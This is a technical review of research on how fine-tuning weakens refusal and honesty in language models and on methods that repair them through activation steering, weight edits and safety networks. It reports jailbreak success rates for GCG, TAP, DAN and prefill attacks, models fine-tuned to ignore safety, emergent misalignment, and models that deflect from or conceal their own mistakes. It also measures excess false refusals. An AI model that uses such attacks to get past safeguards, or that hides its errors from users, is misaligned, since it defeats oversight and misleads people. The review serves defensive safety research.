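d′ = (mean coordinate on harmful prompts − mean coordinate on harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

Three directions all separated harmful from harmless prompts less well in the medical model: the original direction, one recomputed from the medical model, and one computed from a random half of the prompts and scored on the other half. Recomputing the direction therefore did not recover the lost separation.

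Next they measured how much layer 13 adds to the residual stream along a refusal direction r when the prompt is harmful. They call this quantity the write. If W is one of the layer's output matrices and x is its input, the write is r · Wx, summed over the attention and feed-forward steps. With subscript 1 for the original model and 2 for the medical one, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

r · W₁x₁ − r · W₂x₂ = r · (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r · W₁(x₁ − x₂)

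The term with W₁ − W₂ is the loss due to the layer's changed weights, and the term with x₁ − x₂ is the loss due to its changed inputs. The medical model had lost roughly a quarter of the write along both the original and the recomputed direction, and almost none of that loss came from the weights. The layer still worked much as before but received a weaker signal from the layers below. Copying the original output weights back into layer 13 would therefore achieve very little. Adding the missing signal at that layer, as the SPECTRA repair does, could help.

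About three quarters of the write survived, which leaves open why a model with most of its refusal signal would comply. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation from a different experiment. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until its attack success was 0%, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, after which it was 59.6%. To see how the answer took shape, they applied the model's final matrix to the activations at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. It shows which words the model would favor if it had to answer from that layer. They then calculated a margin:

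margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

In the safety-trained model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score near the output. After the benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed above it. On this account, the model still produces a refusal signal, but a stronger push toward compliance outweighs it. Losing a quarter of the refusal signal could be enough to make the model comply when the two signals are close, though nobody has measured both effects in the same model.

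Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. In a version with less safety training, the same phrase cut it from 85.7% to 34.9%. They read this as evidence that knowledge of what to refuse remains intact. This evidence is suggestive, but almost any language model is likely to continue an opening apology as a refusal.

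### A turned direction and an ineffective one

Du and colleagues find that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, while Chhabra and colleagues find that the original direction still works afterward. Both can be right, because the cosine measures only how closely the newly computed direction aligns with the original. Whether the original direction still works depends on how later layers respond when someone adds it to the activations, and they may respond as they did before.

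Chhabra and colleagues tested this in the medical model with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that defeats refusals. GCG succeeded 31% of the time against the unmodified medical model. Building the original direction into layer 13 cut that rate to 4%, while building in the recomputed direction cut it only to 25%. The original direction protected the model better even though fine-tuning had weakened the signal along both directions by a similar amount.

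They attribute the original direction's advantage to selectivity. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, an edit along the original direction acted much more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, while an edit along the recomputed direction acted almost equally on both.

Some of what looks like movement of the refusal mechanism may come from how researchers recompute the refusal direction. They choose the best candidate again each time, and in all five fine-tuned models that Chhabra and colleagues examined, it came from a different layer, a different token position or both than before fine-tuning. In the medical version of Gemma 2 9B, the chosen layer changed from 31 to 21.

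Two studies of safety training suggest that refusal directions computed earlier remain usable later. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried updating the refusal direction continually during fine-tuning, but the updated directions were unstable and often failed the usual addition and removal tests. A direction computed once, in advance, was good enough. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) collected refusal directions at successive stages of safety training and tested them on the finished models. In each model, four to six of these older directions, added one at a time, still pushed compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and two or three pushed it below 10%. Training on an unrelated task might preserve old directions less well than further safety training does.

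A direction can also become ineffective. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on three benign tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Some runs also included 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that resemble jailbreaks, through replay or distillation. Replay trains the model on supplied answers that refuse the harmful requests and comply with the harmless ones. Distillation trains it to match the original model's token scores on the same text.

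After training, they recomputed the refusal direction at a fixed layer, measured its cosine with the original, and removed it from the activations to see how many refusals disappeared:

| Model | Training | Cosine with original | Refusals lost on removal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none (original) | 1.00 | 42% | 52.1% |
| Mistral 7B | tasks only | 0.74 | none; refusals rose | 69.6% |
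| Mistral 7B | tasks and replay | 0.72 | 19% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | tasks and distillation | 0.98 | 32% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | tasks and both | 0.96 | 30% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | none (original) | 1.00 | 69% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | tasks only | 0.89 | 65% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | tasks and replay | 0.83 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | tasks and distillation | 0.99 | 71% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | tasks and both | 0.99 | 54% | 1.4% |

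After replay, Llama refused almost everything harmful, but removing its recomputed refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. In the model trained on the tasks alone, removal eliminated 65%, even though the direction had turned only slightly less. So the cosine is not enough to tell whether a direction still controls refusal. Some other part of the model must have produced most of the refusals after replay, possibly a direction at another layer, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the layer fixed.

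The original direction is therefore a reasonable default for anchoring, but the only way to tell whether it still works in the fine-tuned model is to add or remove it there.

### Emergent misalignment and distance from the training data

Emergent misalignment raises a similar question about shared directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the effect is an ordinary, predictable form of generalization. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then asked each model 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and had a judge model score the answers for harm.

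Their predictor uses only the original model's activations. They average these over the training prompts, then measure how far each test question's activation lies from that average, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. This distance compares different prompts in one model, so it doesn't measure drift, which is the change in the same prompt's activation between two models. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

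The result is probably less precise than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by distance, averaged the scores in each group, and reported the layer with the best correlation, and these choices all tend to strengthen a correlation. Open-endedness is also a confounder. In the three advice datasets, questions close to the training data were more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Insecure code did not show this pattern but still gave the negative correlation. At a finer scale, adding a random token to a question often changed how harmful the answers were, but distance hardly predicted the change.

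Li and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets develop similar misalignment directions only when the datasets have similar form. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found nearly the same direction across different datasets. If that were true in general, one direction could repair all the models. In Li and colleagues' measurements on Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format alone made a large difference in Qwen, where the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code.

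Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time on the standard questions. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The test covered only one model and one layer, but it shows that a correction taken from one fine-tuned model can make another more misaligned.

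Li and colleagues also argue against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. When they instead used a system prompt to tell the original models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08 across four models. But the correlation varied widely between models, and in Olmo it was −0.66, about the same as with fine-tuning, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest.

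### Why drift that tracks harm may not cause it

In Asif and Amiri's table, attack success rises at every checkpoint as alignment falls and cone drift grows. They take this as a sign that internal damage and unsafe behavior are tightly coupled. However, anything that changes steadily during training, such as the number of updates, would show the same pattern. Drift may cause the unsafe behavior, or the same weight changes could cause both separately.

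Preserving behavior can also reduce drift. SafeHold, the defense in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trains the model to keep its safe response preferences and the openings of its refusals. It doesn't constrain angles, but the average turn still fell from 54.4° to 20.4°. A small turn after a successful defense is therefore weak evidence that the defense worked by preventing the turn.

The results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado are harder to reconcile with drift as the cause. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with replay rotated the direction by almost the same amount, yet attack success was 70% after the tasks alone and 1% with replay. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original direction doesn't explain the difference in attack success either. This gap is the length of the new difference in means multiplied by its cosine with the original direction.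 In Llama, it works out at roughly 78% of its original size after the tasks alone and 75% with replay, but attack success was 38% and 1%. Distillation kept Mistral's direction almost exactly in place, and attack success stayed near the original model's 52%, which illustrates that an anchor cannot improve on its reference. However, with replay the model refused 66% of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, up from 13%.

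Du and colleagues call the causal link a guess and test it with their ProCon penalty, which reduced both the rotation and the attack success rate. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. But the penalty applies at every layer and to every token of the training answers, so it may restrain training in other ways too. It also constrains the refusal coordinate rather than the angle. If it works for the reason they propose, the result supports the view that losing the signal along the original direction is harmful, but provides less evidence about rotation.

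A direct test would change the refusal coordinate and leave everything else in the activation alone. It needs both models, running on the same prompts:

1. In the fine-tuned model, reset the coordinate to its value in the original model. If its loss caused the harm, refusals should return.
2. In the original model, set the coordinate to its value in the fine-tuned model. Refusals should now disappear.
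3. Make changes of the same size along random directions. These should have little effect.

The test should include harmless prompts as well, because a large enough push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse anything.

Guo and colleagues performed a two-way exchange of this kind, but with whole activations. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activation at the position where the answer begins with the other model's activation, and measured how much of the difference in the refusal margin it transferred:

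effect = (margin after the swap − margin before) / (other model's margin − margin before)

Moving the safety-trained model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse swap made the safety-trained model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

This conclusion is too strong. Only a rescaling step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so copying the whole activation there almost guarantees the other model's first word, wherever the damage began. Swaps at earlier layers had smaller effects, which suggests that later computation matters. But those swaps replaced the activation at only one token position, so later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at all the others.

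A more informative experiment would transfer only the refusal coordinate, at every token position, in a middle layer such as layer 13 of the medical Llama 2. If refusals returned, the weaker signal from earlier layers would be enough to explain their loss. If they did not, fine-tuning must also have changed something this coordinate does not capture, such as how later layers respond to it.

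## Experiments that repair refusal after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning leaves most of the refusal signal in place, a small correction might be enough to restore refusals. Anyone can try this on a downloaded fine-tuned model if the original model is also public. Judging the result requires running the same test on the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. If the repaired model refuses harmful requests about as often as the original, it has recovered what it lost. If it refuses many more, the repair has made it more cautious than the original, and it may also be refusing some harmless requests.

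### How SPECTRA amplifies the refusal signal

SPECTRA, the method of Chhabra and colleagues, edits the matrices through which one layer's attention and feed-forward steps write to the residual stream. If W is one of these matrices in the fine-tuned model and r is the original model's refusal direction, the new matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and rᵀ is r written as a row, so rᵀv is the dot product r · v. The matrix Π projects onto outputs typical of harmful prompts. To build it, Chhabra and colleagues run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and collect the outputs of W. They apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the outputs they account for. Π keeps only the top-ranked directions.

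For an input x, the matrix used to produce h = Wx. Now it produces

W′x = Wx + α r rᵀ Π W x = h + α (r · Πh) r

Because r · Πh is a single number, the edit adds a multiple of r to the layer's output, as steering does. Ordinary steering adds the same multiple on every prompt, but here the multiple is β = α (r · Πh), which is large only if the layer's output already had a large component along r.

SPECTRA therefore amplifies the refusal part of a layer's output. If r has length 1 and we leave out Π, it multiplies that part, r · h, by 1 + α. Suppose a layer's output has 3 units toward refusal on a harmful prompt and −1 on a harmless one. With α = 0.5, these become 4.5 and −1.5. Adding a constant 1.5 units would also give 4.5 on the harmful prompt, but it would move the harmless one to 0.5, toward refusal. This difference probably helps explain why SPECTRA causes few false refusals. Because SPECTRA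 only amplifies, it cannot restore a refusal signal that fine-tuning has erased completely.

The edit's strength depends on the length of r as well as on α. For Llama 2, α ranges from 0.03 to 0.1. If r had length 1, these values would strengthen one layer's refusal output by at most 10%, which seems small because the medical model had lost about a quarter of it. But the formula uses r, not the scaled version r̂. If r keeps its full length, the edit multiplies the output by 1 + α‖r‖², which could be much larger than 1.1.

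In the Llama models, Π keeps between half and three quarters of the 4,096 possible directions, so it probably also keeps much of the outputs on harmless prompts. On the medical Llama model, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 31% to 4% in a test that omitted Π, and was 6% with Π and a different α. Most of the selectivity therefore probably comes from r.

That fits Chhabra and colleagues' explanation that the original direction worked better because the recomputed one was less selective at the last token of the prompt. The original direction comes from that token, and the recomputed one from four tokens earlier. The choice of layer also mattered. They got the 4% by editing layer 13, where the recomputed direction comes from. When they edited layer 14, where the original direction comes from, GCG still succeeded 20% of the time. They compared directions and layers on only this one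 model, so it's hard to say how general either result is.

### Results on five public models

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on medical, law and finance versions of Llama 2 7B chat and on medical and finance versions of Gemma 2 9B, all publicly available. The plain requests are 100 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. In adversarial decoding, the attacker changes how the model samples its words. GPTFuzz and TAP, like GCG, search automatically for jailbreaks, and the team ran GCG's search on the repaired models as well as the unrepaired ones. The in-domain requests are harmful questions about medicine, law or finance. The table gives attack success in percent, before and after the repair:

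| Model | Plain | Adversarial decoding | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 medical | 0 → 0 | 18.4 → 9.6 | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.78 → 11.56 |
| Llama 2 law | 0 → 0 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2 finance | 0 → 0 | 29 → 29 | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.45 → 7.05 |
| Gemma 2 medical | 1 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.6 | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.44 |
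| Gemma 2 finance | 21 → 0 | 49.2 → 16 | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.83 → 7.04 |

The results varied widely. The Gemma finance model improved greatly on everything except TAP. The Llama finance model improved against TAP and somewhat against GCG, but adversarial decoding and GPTFuzz worked exactly as well against it as before. Its in-domain improvement was two prompts out of 142.

Four of the five models already refused at least 99% of the plain requests before the repair, so the results mostly concern jailbreak resistance and specialist requests. They provide little evidence about whether SPECTRA can restore ordinary refusals. Only the Gemma finance model had clearly lost some ordinary refusals, and it regained them after the repair.

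Chhabra and colleagues also chose α and the size of Π separately for each model. They describe the tuning as mild, but their only reported sweep over α measures GCG success, which is also one of the test scores. SPECTRA might give weaker results on a new model with untuned settings.

The repair did little harm to the models' abilities. Both medical models kept exactly the same accuracy on two medical benchmarks. On the law and finance benchmarks, changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 3.3. The largest loss on any general benchmark was the Gemma finance model's drop from 91% to 86% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

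### Recovered refusals or added caution

To measure false refusals, Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA raised the false-refusal rate by 0.2 points on average and by at most 1.3 points, on the Gemma finance model. Plain activation addition raised it by 94.0 points, and conditional steering, which is meant to intervene only on prompts that meet a condition, raised it by 61.9 points.

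These gaps partly reflect the settings. A model that refuses harmless instructions 94 points more often is refusing nearly all of them, and with a weaker push it would have refused fewer. The comparison doesn't include attack success for the rival methods, so we can't tell how many false refusals each would cause at the same level of safety. Alpaca instructions are also an easy test because few of them look dangerous, unlike the harmless requests that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model often refused after replay.

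A more basic problem is that the results compare each fine-tuned model only with its repaired version. Without scores for the original Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models, we can't tell whether the models repaired with SPECTRA resist attacks as well as the originals, less well or better.

Repairing refusal could make a model more cautious than it was before fine-tuning, because a similar edit increases refusal even in models whose safety training is intact. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) strengthened the refusal direction in such chat models. Their method, ROSI, raised the refusal rate of Yi 6B on harmful requests from 81.3% to 99.5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 90.7% to 36.7%. Across nine models, compliance with harmless instructions changed by between −7.2 and +1.0 points.

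ROSI changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α r̂ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The edit adds α (w̄ · x) r̂ to the output, where w̄ · x is the average of the entries of h. That average has no obvious connection with refusal, so ROSI's edit should be less selective than SPECTRA's. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, ROSI raised false refusals by 7.5 points on average.

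Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to repair four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. When the team computed the refusal direction without prompting the models to refuse, three of the four refused even fewer harmful requests after the edit. The method worked much better when a system prompt told the models to reject harmful requests during that computation. This supports using a reference from before the fine-tuning, because a model that rarely refuses gives a poor estimate of its own refusal direction.

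With the better direction, the Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 8B refused all plain harmful requests, up from 65.8%. But the "DAN" jailbreak, a role-play prompt, still worked 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%, so perfect refusal of plain requests doesn't show that a repair has worked.

### HyperSafe's generated safety network

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, leave the fine-tuned model's weights and activations alone. They add a small network that reads the activations and decides whether the model should answer at all. They prepare it once for each original model:

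1. Fine-tune the original model separately on 18 datasets, which gives 18 fine-tuned models.
2. Freeze each of these and train a safety network beside it. The network has 12 small layers and gives each prompt a score from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. It learns from about 7,000 harmful prompts and from harmless prompts in the model's own task.
3. Take a fingerprint of each fine-tuned model by running 50 prompts from its task and averaging the final token's activation at every layer.
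4. Train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn each fingerprint into the matching safety network.

The owner of a new fine-tuned model then takes its fingerprint and lets the hypernetwork generate a safety network, which takes less than a minute on one GPU. A prompt that scores above 0.5 gets a refusal, and any other prompt gets exactly the answer the fine-tuned model would have given. The owner needs some typical task prompts, but no harmful prompts, no further training and no copy of the original model. The safety network adds 3% to 4% to the number of parameters.

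The team tested 12 tasks that the hypernetwork had not seen in training. With Llama 3 8B, the average share of harmful answers on BeaverTails requests was 4.0% for the original model, 22.4% after fine-tuning and 0.1% with the safety network. Results were similar on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, the harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' audit. HyperSafe therefore makes the model more cautious than the original, as expected, since the safety network is trained on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, not on the original model's refusals. All three test sets consist of plain requests, so we don't know how easily a jailbreak would get past the safety network.

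Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama 3 and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen2 7B. Llama 3's losses were larger on two tasks. Its accuracy at classifying news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and its score on Dolly instructions fell from 37.8 to 34.4. These losses almost certainly come from harmless prompts that the safety network blocked, because the fine-tuned model answers unblocked prompts as it would without the network. If a refusal scores zero and the blocked prompts were of average difficulty, the network blocked about 4% of the news articles and 9% of the Dolly instructions.

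The importance of the fingerprint is less clear. A safety network generated for a LoRA model worked unchanged on a version with all its weights fine-tuned on the same task, which suggests that the network doesn't depend closely on the exact model. When Aliev and colleagues took fingerprints without task-specific prompts, average accuracy on four tasks fell by 1.5 points, while harmful answers rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. So a good fingerprint seems to help mainly by preventing false refusals. The choice of training datasets affected safety more. Removing the instruction-following datasets raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%.

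### Restoring, merging and retraining weights

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, use activations to decide which weights to restore. For both the original and the fine-tuned model, they average the last token's activation over 256 harmful prompts, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. They then calculate how each weight in the fine-tuned model would have to change to make the two averages match. Among the weights that would move back toward their original values, the method resets the most influential 0.2% to those values, then repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. If task performance drops by more than 5%, it can stop early or undo some of the resets.

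The experiments covered 125 repaired models, spanning five original models, five tasks and five amounts of harmful training data. Harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74% on average, and task performance fell by 2.9%. The five original models averaged about 3.7% harmful answers, so these repairs also overshot, leaving the rate below its original level. The overshoot was largest in Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The original Mistral answered 35.5% of the HEx-PHI requests, the fine-tuned model 87.3% and the repaired model 1.8%.

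This happened even though the repaired models' average activations on harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals', so matching an average activation evidently doesn't guarantee matching behavior. Yang and colleagues found that the repair also moved activations on harmless prompts closer to those on harmful ones. In Gemma 2B, the cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.81 in the original model and 0.97 after the repair. They use this shift to explain the extra refusals of harmful prompts, but it could equally cause refusals of harmless prompts, which scores on a narrow task might not reveal.

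The most direct form of anchoring adds the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' average activations on harmful requests back while the fine-tuned model runs. In one model, this cut harmful answers from 56.4% to 20.1%, but the task score fell from 94.3 to 86.6. The starting scores match those of a Llama 2 7B model trained to recognize AI-polished abstracts, for which restoring weights left a task score of 90.3. The activation correction probably lowers the task score more because it is the same for every prompt. It undoes the average drift on harmful requests, but it also changes the activations for every abstract the model classifies. Removing the part of the correction that lay along the average activation for harmless prompts and doubling the rest reduced harmful answers to 3.4%, but also lowered the task score to 74.3.

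Other repairs change weights without matching activations. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate copy of the original model extra safety training, then finds the layers where the fine-tuning update departs from the weight changes that originally made the model safe, and blends only those layers with the safer copy. In Llama 2 7B trained on math, this reduced harmful answers from 27.8% to 7.5%, compared with 5.0% in the original, and kept about 91% of the gain in accuracy. In Qwen2 7B, the merged model was safer than the original, as expected given the added safety training. Chhabra and colleagues measured false refusals, which the SafeMERGE tests did not cover, and found an average rise of 15.0 points.

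*Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) edits individual neurons. It selects those that are important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and projects their LoRA weights onto the difference between the safety-trained model and its untrained base. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on Alpaca, this lowered the average harm score from 2.94 to 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the model fine-tuned on math, it lowered the score from 3.95 to 1.94 and accuracy from 54.2% to 53.2%. A keyword test still counted 45% of the repaired math model's answers as compliance, so the size of the remaining problem depends heavily on the measure. The main results, like SPECTRA's, omit the original model's scores.

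*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights to make harmful answers less likely while avoiding changes that would hurt performance on the task. The method estimates the curvature of the loss on ordinary data, which shows how quickly performance gets worse as the weights move in each direction, and takes smaller steps in directions where the curvature is higher. The repair cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original model's 1.4%. But it recovered only about half of the lost resistance to an attack that supplies the first few words of a compliant answer. That attack worked on 47.4% of prompts in the original model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair.

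Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does not erase safety, because the losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.99 in four of six models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation would still be 1 if fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor.

A developer can also train the model to refuse again. Chhabra and colleagues describe preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones, as the most common remedy, but they object that it is expensive and needs preference data from the model's own domain. Retraining on very little data is cheap but can badly damage the model's other abilities. Aliev and colleagues tested a method that retrains on a single safety example. Harmful answers from Llama 3 8B fell to 0.7%, but its average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%,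 and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Qwen2's accuracy fell less, from 73.0% to 66.6%.

The table collects the results that include a score for the original model. The studies use different requests and judges, so only comparisons within a row are safe:

| Repair | Fine-tuned model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Task score: fine-tuned → repaired |
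|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial restoration, Yang and colleagues | 125 models, averaged | 3.7% | 33.25% | 1.74% | down 2.9% |
| SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, math | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Curvature-aware repair, Bach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | loss 1.2 → 1.3 |
| HyperSafe, Aliev and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 12 tasks | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% | 69.3 → 68.5 |
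| One safety example, in Aliev and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 12 tasks | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.7% | 69.3 → 54.0 |

SafeMERGE and the curvature-aware repair came closest to restoring the original model's rate of harmful answers, with both ending slightly above it. The other three ended below it.

### Whether a repair survives more fine-tuning

None of these studies fine-tuned a repaired model again and then repeated the safety tests. This omission matters more for models with public weights, which anyone can train further, than for models that a company fine-tunes on its own servers, where it can apply the repair after every job.

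The nearest evidence comes from Bach and colleagues, who moved the weights of Qwen2.5 7B in random directions and measured how long the model stayed safe. The repaired model had a robustness score of 56.1, compared with 32.1 for the best competing method and 21.1 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. But random changes are a much weaker test than fine-tuning, which moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the task loss. When the data is harmful, lowering that loss directly trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

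Han and colleagues tested whether a repair survives later repairs. They corrected a model for general safety and then for animal abuse, child abuse and terrorism in turn. The harm score for privacy requests fell from 2.36 to 1.56 after the first correction and was down to 1.27 after the last, although none of the later corrections targeted privacy. The keyword test didn't show the same lasting improvement, with compliance falling from 34% to 14% and then rising to 36%. Each new correction also pushes the model toward safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether a repair would survive training on a new task, which may push the model away from safety.

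SPECTRA's formula gives some reason to expect that its repair would wear off with further fine-tuning. In the medical Llama model, almost all of the lost signal was due to weaker inputs from earlier layers, and SPECTRA multiplies those inputs. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the refusal signal to 75% of its original strength and the edit multiplies it by 4/3, restoring it to 100%. If another round of training weakens the inputs by a quarter again, the signal falls back to 75%. The edit would still be in the weights, but restoring the full signal would require a larger multiplier.

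HyperSafe's safety network sits outside the model, so further training of the model alone would not change the network's weights. That training would still shift the activations the network reads, but its success on fully fine-tuned models suggests that it tolerates some change. Generating a new network also takes less than a minute. However, a user who has the model's weights can switch the network off.

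There is little reason to expect a repair to withstand further fine-tuning better than the original safety training did. Qi and colleagues removed many of the original Llama 2's refusals with only five weight updates. A repair that returned a model exactly to its original state would leave it just as easy to damage again.

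## Experiments that repair honesty after fine-tuning

The two main attempts to repair honesty after fine-tuning address different kinds of dishonesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations while it runs and test for lying and concealment. Shi and colleagues restore some of the original weights and test for bluffing.

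### An honesty direction with a boundary

Herbster and colleagues take their direction from the original model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a system prompt gives the model a role and tells it about a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. The model answers once with a prompt that ends by telling it to report truthfully, and once with a prompt that ends by telling it to deflect. Leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest, whereas omissions on MASK do not.

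They average the activations over each answer and fit a logistic regression, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the two groups:

P(honest) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. Dividing w by its length gives the honesty direction v̂, and each activation has an honesty coordinate ρ = v̂ · h. The classifier is undecided where w · h + b = 0, which puts the boundary at

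m = −b / ‖w‖

On Llama, this direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the ordinary difference in means. The classifier is therefore useful mainly for its boundary, which lets a method skip some tokens.

### Three steering rules

The team compared three rules, each with a strength α:

- Uniform steering changes every token: ρ′ = ρ + αΔ, where Δ is the gap between the average honest and dishonest coordinates.
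- Target steering changes a token only if ρ < m, and then sets ρ′ = μ + αs, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the honest coordinates.
- Reflection also acts only if ρ < m, and then sets ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1 this is a mirror image across the boundary.

Suppose dishonest answers average 0, honest answers average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 2. Three tokens would move as follows:

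| Token | Start | Uniform, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Reflection, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dishonest | −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Just below the boundary | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Honest | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The Llama experiments used much stronger settings, with α = 4 for uniform steering, 36 for target steering and 4 for reflection. In this example, target steering would move both of the first two tokens to 22. Reflection would move the first to 23 but the second only to 5.5, because its push shrinks near the boundary. Target steering at this setting clearly doesn't restore the original model's values, since it aims 36 standard deviations above the honest average. That distance is less extreme than it sounds, because s describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.

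On 112 new scenarios, a judge model scored the original Llama's honesty at 93 out of 100 under the truthful prompt and 24 under the deflecting one. With the deflecting prompt still in place, uniform steering raised the score to 75, target steering to 77 and reflection to 62. When the team steered only the answer's activations and not the prompt's, the scores were between 38 and 42. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weakening the deflecting instruction as the model reads it. Fine-tuned models are a different test because their misbehavior comes from their weights rather than from a prompt.

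### A misaligned finance model

For that test, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data until it showed emergent misalignment. They then steered it along the direction from the original model:

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | With target steering | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
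| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered MASK honesty by 10 points from its original score of about 56%, and target steering then raised it by 33 points. The steered model is more honest under pressure than the original model, so target steering is a new intervention rather than a restoration of the original behavior.

The same steering also works on the original Llama, which had lost no honesty to fine-tuning. In a separate MASK test, target steering raised its score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. Most of the gain on the finance model therefore has little to do with undoing the fine-tuning. The extra honesty may be welcome, since the original model also did badly on MASK, but it doesn't show how much of the original mechanism came back.

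The two steered models make a better comparison. With target steering, the finance model scored 79.4% and the original 81.2%. With reflection, they scored 74.6% and 75.5%. These gaps of 1.8 and 0.9 points are smaller than the 2.7-point gap between the original's two unsteered scores, 56.3% and 53.6%. On this benchmark, then, almost no loss of honesty from fine-tuning remained after steering.

Herbster and colleagues' result supports the conclusion that an honesty direction from the trusted model still had a strong effect after this fine-tuning. It does not establish their stronger claim that fine-tuning left the direction unrotated, because they do not report recomputing it in the finance model. An old direction can keep working even if a newly computed one points elsewhere, as happened with refusal in the medical Llama 2.

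Part of the gain could also be evasion, which MASK does not count as lying and which the steering results do not show separately.
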